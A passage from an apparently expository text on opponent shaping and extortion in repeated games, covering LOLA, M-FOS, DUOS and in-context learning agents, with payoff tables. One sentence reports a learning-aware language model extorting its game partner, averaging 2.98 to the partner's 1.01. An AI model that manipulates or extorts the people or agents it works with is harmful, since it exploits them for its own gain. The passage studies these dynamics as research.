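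A large look-ahead fails because LOLA assumes the partner's policy will keep changing in its current direction. That direction shifts as the two policies change, so a large look-ahead leads the agent to prepare for a policy its partner never adopts.

Hutter also tested whether ordinary learners could keep cooperating if they started close to the counterpart of tit-for-tat, but their cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps. When a partner nearly always returns cooperation, an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, because this avoids occasional rounds of retaliation. But it also removes the partner's reason to cooperate. LOLA agents stayed conditional because the added term accounts for this effect on the partner.

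In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with a look-ahead of 3 gained no advantage over a partner with a look-ahead of 1, but in Chicken it earned 33.0 on average to the partner's 9.8. The payoffs in Chicken were 30 each for mutual cooperation, −30 each for mutual defection, and 40 for a lone defector, whose partner got 0. The same agent earned even more against a partner with a look-ahead of 10, averaging 39.4 to the partner's 1.0, so looking further ahead than the partner is not always an advantage. When both agents used an approximate version of the method with a large look-ahead, they could end up in mutual defection, each expecting the other to give way.

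### Extortion

Extortion is a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2012. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, one of them cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round | Extorter's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
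| Only the partner defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extorter defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the partner's strategy, the extorter's long-run average reward exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by three times as much as the partner's does. If the partner always defects, both earn 1. If the partner always cooperates, it earns 1.91, while the extorter defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and earns 3.73. A selfish partner therefore does best by cooperating.

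This differs from exploiting an agent with a generous preference. An agent with an SVO of 45° under the cosine formula keeps cooperating with a defector, at a loss, because it values its partner's reward. An extorted agent cooperates because that raises its own game reward, even if it doesn't care about its partner, and it ends up better off than if both defected.

Learning-aware agents can go beyond extortion when their partner is an ordinary learner. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduces M-FOS, a method in which an agent learns from many episodes how its policy affects its partner's later behaviour. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the ordinary learner −2.14. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees an average of at least −2 in this game. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until its partner is cooperative enough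 to exploit. When the partner could instead see M-FOS's next policy and work out its best reply, the two agents' payoffs were related almost linearly, as is typical of extortion.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in the game with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Their method, DUOS, trains a rule for updating a policy. Once trained, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and observations during play. SHAPER, another of the methods, relies on a network that retains information from earlier matches. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds. The table gives average rewards per round.

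| Learning-aware agent | Its reward | Ordinary learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| LOLA, estimating its partner's policy | 2.90 | 2.60 |

By the end, the ordinary learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. To test whether the final DUOS policy alone could cause this, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with that policy fixed from the first match, and the ordinary learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Unlike an extortion strategy, the final policy therefore does not make cooperation worthwhile. DUOS has to keep changing its policy, and it gains because its partner learns from matches that are already over.

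An agent can therefore be exploited because of what it values or because of how it learns. More experience could protect an ordinary learner if the learner came to anticipate the later change in its partner's policy, but it would not protect the 45° agent, which already gets what it prefers.

Large language models can do this too. In one game in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a learning-aware model averaged a reward of 2.98 per step, while its partner averaged 1.01.

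However, the partner can also benefit. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents in a two-player version of Cleanup. Ordinary learners paired with the learning-aware agents did more of the cleaning, but still earned more than when paired with agents trained by the other methods tested. The agents attacked each other less, and the cleaner river produced more apples.

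### How extortion can lead to cooperation

If two agents both use the extortion strategy in the table, each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's. That is possible only if both gains are zero, so both agents earn 1. Either agent could then earn more by cooperating more often.

Meulemans and colleagues observed this shift in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Learning-aware agents first trained against ordinary learners and learned to extort them. When two of these agents then trained together, they moved from extortion to cooperation. Agents also learned to cooperate when they trained in a mixed group of ordinary learners and other learning-aware agents, while a group with only learning-aware agents ended in mutual defection. In the mixed group, meeting ordinary learners taught the agents that they could influence a partner, which led them away from constant defection, and meeting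 each other led them away from extortion.

The same reasoning gives another explanation for why LOLA can fail when it looks too far ahead. Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of ordinary learning steps that a LOLA agent predicts for its partner. After a few predicted steps, the imagined partner is still similar to the real one, which is also a LOLA agent and resists extortion. After many steps, the imagined partner behaves more like an ordinary learner, so the agent learns to extort. Two such agents earned little because each tried to extort the other. When the researchers froze one of these policies and trained a new ordinary learner against it, the policy extorted the learner.

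The evidence for cooperation is less secure than the evidence for extortion. Lee and colleagues rebuilt Meulemans and colleagues' method without the original code, which had not been released. They reproduced the extortion but not the cooperation in mixed groups. A difference between the two versions may explain the failure.

Agents trained with different methods also did badly together in Lee and colleagues' comparison. When M-FOS played SHAPER in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they averaged 1.42 and 1.35, much closer to the scores for mutual defection than for mutual cooperation. In a version of Chicken where the reward is 0 for a crash and 1 for giving way, the same two agents averaged only 0.06 and 0.26. Both had trained only against ordinary learners, which give way.

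Two DUOS agents, by contrast, cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. But when DUOS played a copy of itself in training, the researchers credited each agent with the average of their two returns, so their cooperation is not evidence that selfish agents would learn to cooperate.

With more than two players, according to *Leading the Pack* (2023), cooperation becomes harder to reach.

### Learning to adapt within an episode

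In all these methods, designers build learning awareness into the agent or its training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues asked whether learning awareness could arise from ordinary reinforcement learning with varied partners.

The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, they got 1 each if both cooperated and 0 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other got −1. Each agent's neural network received the full history of the game, so the agent could change its behaviour during a game while the network's weights stayed fixed. This kind of adaptation is called in-context learning. The weights changed more slowly, through training over many games.

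Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy. The fixed policy had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish learner could simply defect against the SVO bots. Many of these random policies, however, responded to the agent's moves, so the agent had a reason to work out how its partner behaved.

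Weis and colleagues tried A2C, a standard actor-critic method, and a method they call predictive policy improvement. The second method trains a network to predict the rest of the game and favours moves with a higher predicted reward. Both led to cooperation between learning agents across 10 random seeds.

The team then removed parts of the design to see which were necessary:

- **No fixed partners.** Agents that trained only with another learning agent ended in mutual defection.
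- **Known partners.** The agents also ended in mutual defection if they were told at the start which fixed policy they faced, or that their partner was another learner.

Removing the fixed partners also changed the games used to pretrain the predictive method's network. That change cannot explain the whole result, because A2C was not pretrained and also failed. Agents that know who their partner is don't need to infer its policy from its moves. They may also be able to learn a separate policy for other learners, and then what they learn from the fixed partners would no longer affect how they treat each other.

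To test their explanation of the cooperation, the researchers trained agents in stages. They first trained an agent against only fixed policies, and it learned to identify its partner's behaviour and adopt the best reply within a single episode. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its partner can be led into cooperating on unequal terms. With the predictive method, the extorter earned about 0.9 per round, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation but more than its partner earned. With A2C, it earned about 1.25, though its behaviour was less regular and may not have been simple extortion.

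Finally, the researchers paired two extorters. Within each episode, the agents' attempts to extort each other made both more cooperative. Training then reinforced this cooperation in the weights, and with the predictive method both agents became cooperative. A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

The agents in the full experiment are thus both ordinary learners and learning-aware agents. They adapt quickly within an episode, which makes them vulnerable to extortion, and they learn to extort through slower training. The experiment covered only the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, so we don't yet know whether this also happens in larger games.

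### Different preferences and ideas of fairness

Nearly all the learning-aware agents above are selfish. None of these experiments compares learning-aware agents with different social value orientations, or pairs a selfish one with one whose preferences include guilt or envy, so they do not show which would exploit the other. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) more directly addresses how preferences and learning awareness combine.

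A selfish learning-aware agent can act as if it cared about fairness. Hutter analysed a game in which a proposer divides 10 dollars, either equally or by keeping 8 and offering 2. The responder always accepts an equal split but can refuse the unequal one, which leaves both with nothing. An ordinary learner playing the responder always moves towards accepting the 2 dollars, since that is better than nothing. A LOLA responder sometimes moves towards refusing, because the proposer learns to offer equal splits once the chance that the unequal one is accepted falls below 5/8. An observer could easily mistake this for envy, although the responder's reward depends only on the money it receives itself.

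In their work on disagreements about fairness, Stastny and colleagues also trained LOLA agents without giving them any standard of fairness. In the lopsided meeting game, where the agents get 4 and 1 at one place and 2 each at the other, different pairs settled on different places. The team then sorted the agents by the standard that best matched their outcome. Agents from pairs with different outcomes often failed to coordinate when they met. Chance differences in training, rather than different preferences, caused their disagreement.

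In the more complex grid game, most LOLA agents reached fairly equal outcomes, so there was little disagreement to study. The agents with explicit standards used a different method. They learned a cooperative policy in advance and punished departures from it, but did not anticipate how their partner would learn.

With that method, the agents' score depended on which of them held which standard. When the first agent aimed for the largest total and the second also cared about equality, they scored 0.12 on a scale where 1 is best. When they swapped standards, they scored 0.92. The game's most productive outcome favours one of the two agents. A likely explanation is that conflict arises only when the disadvantaged agent wants equality, because its partner then mistakes its attempts to get a larger share for defection.
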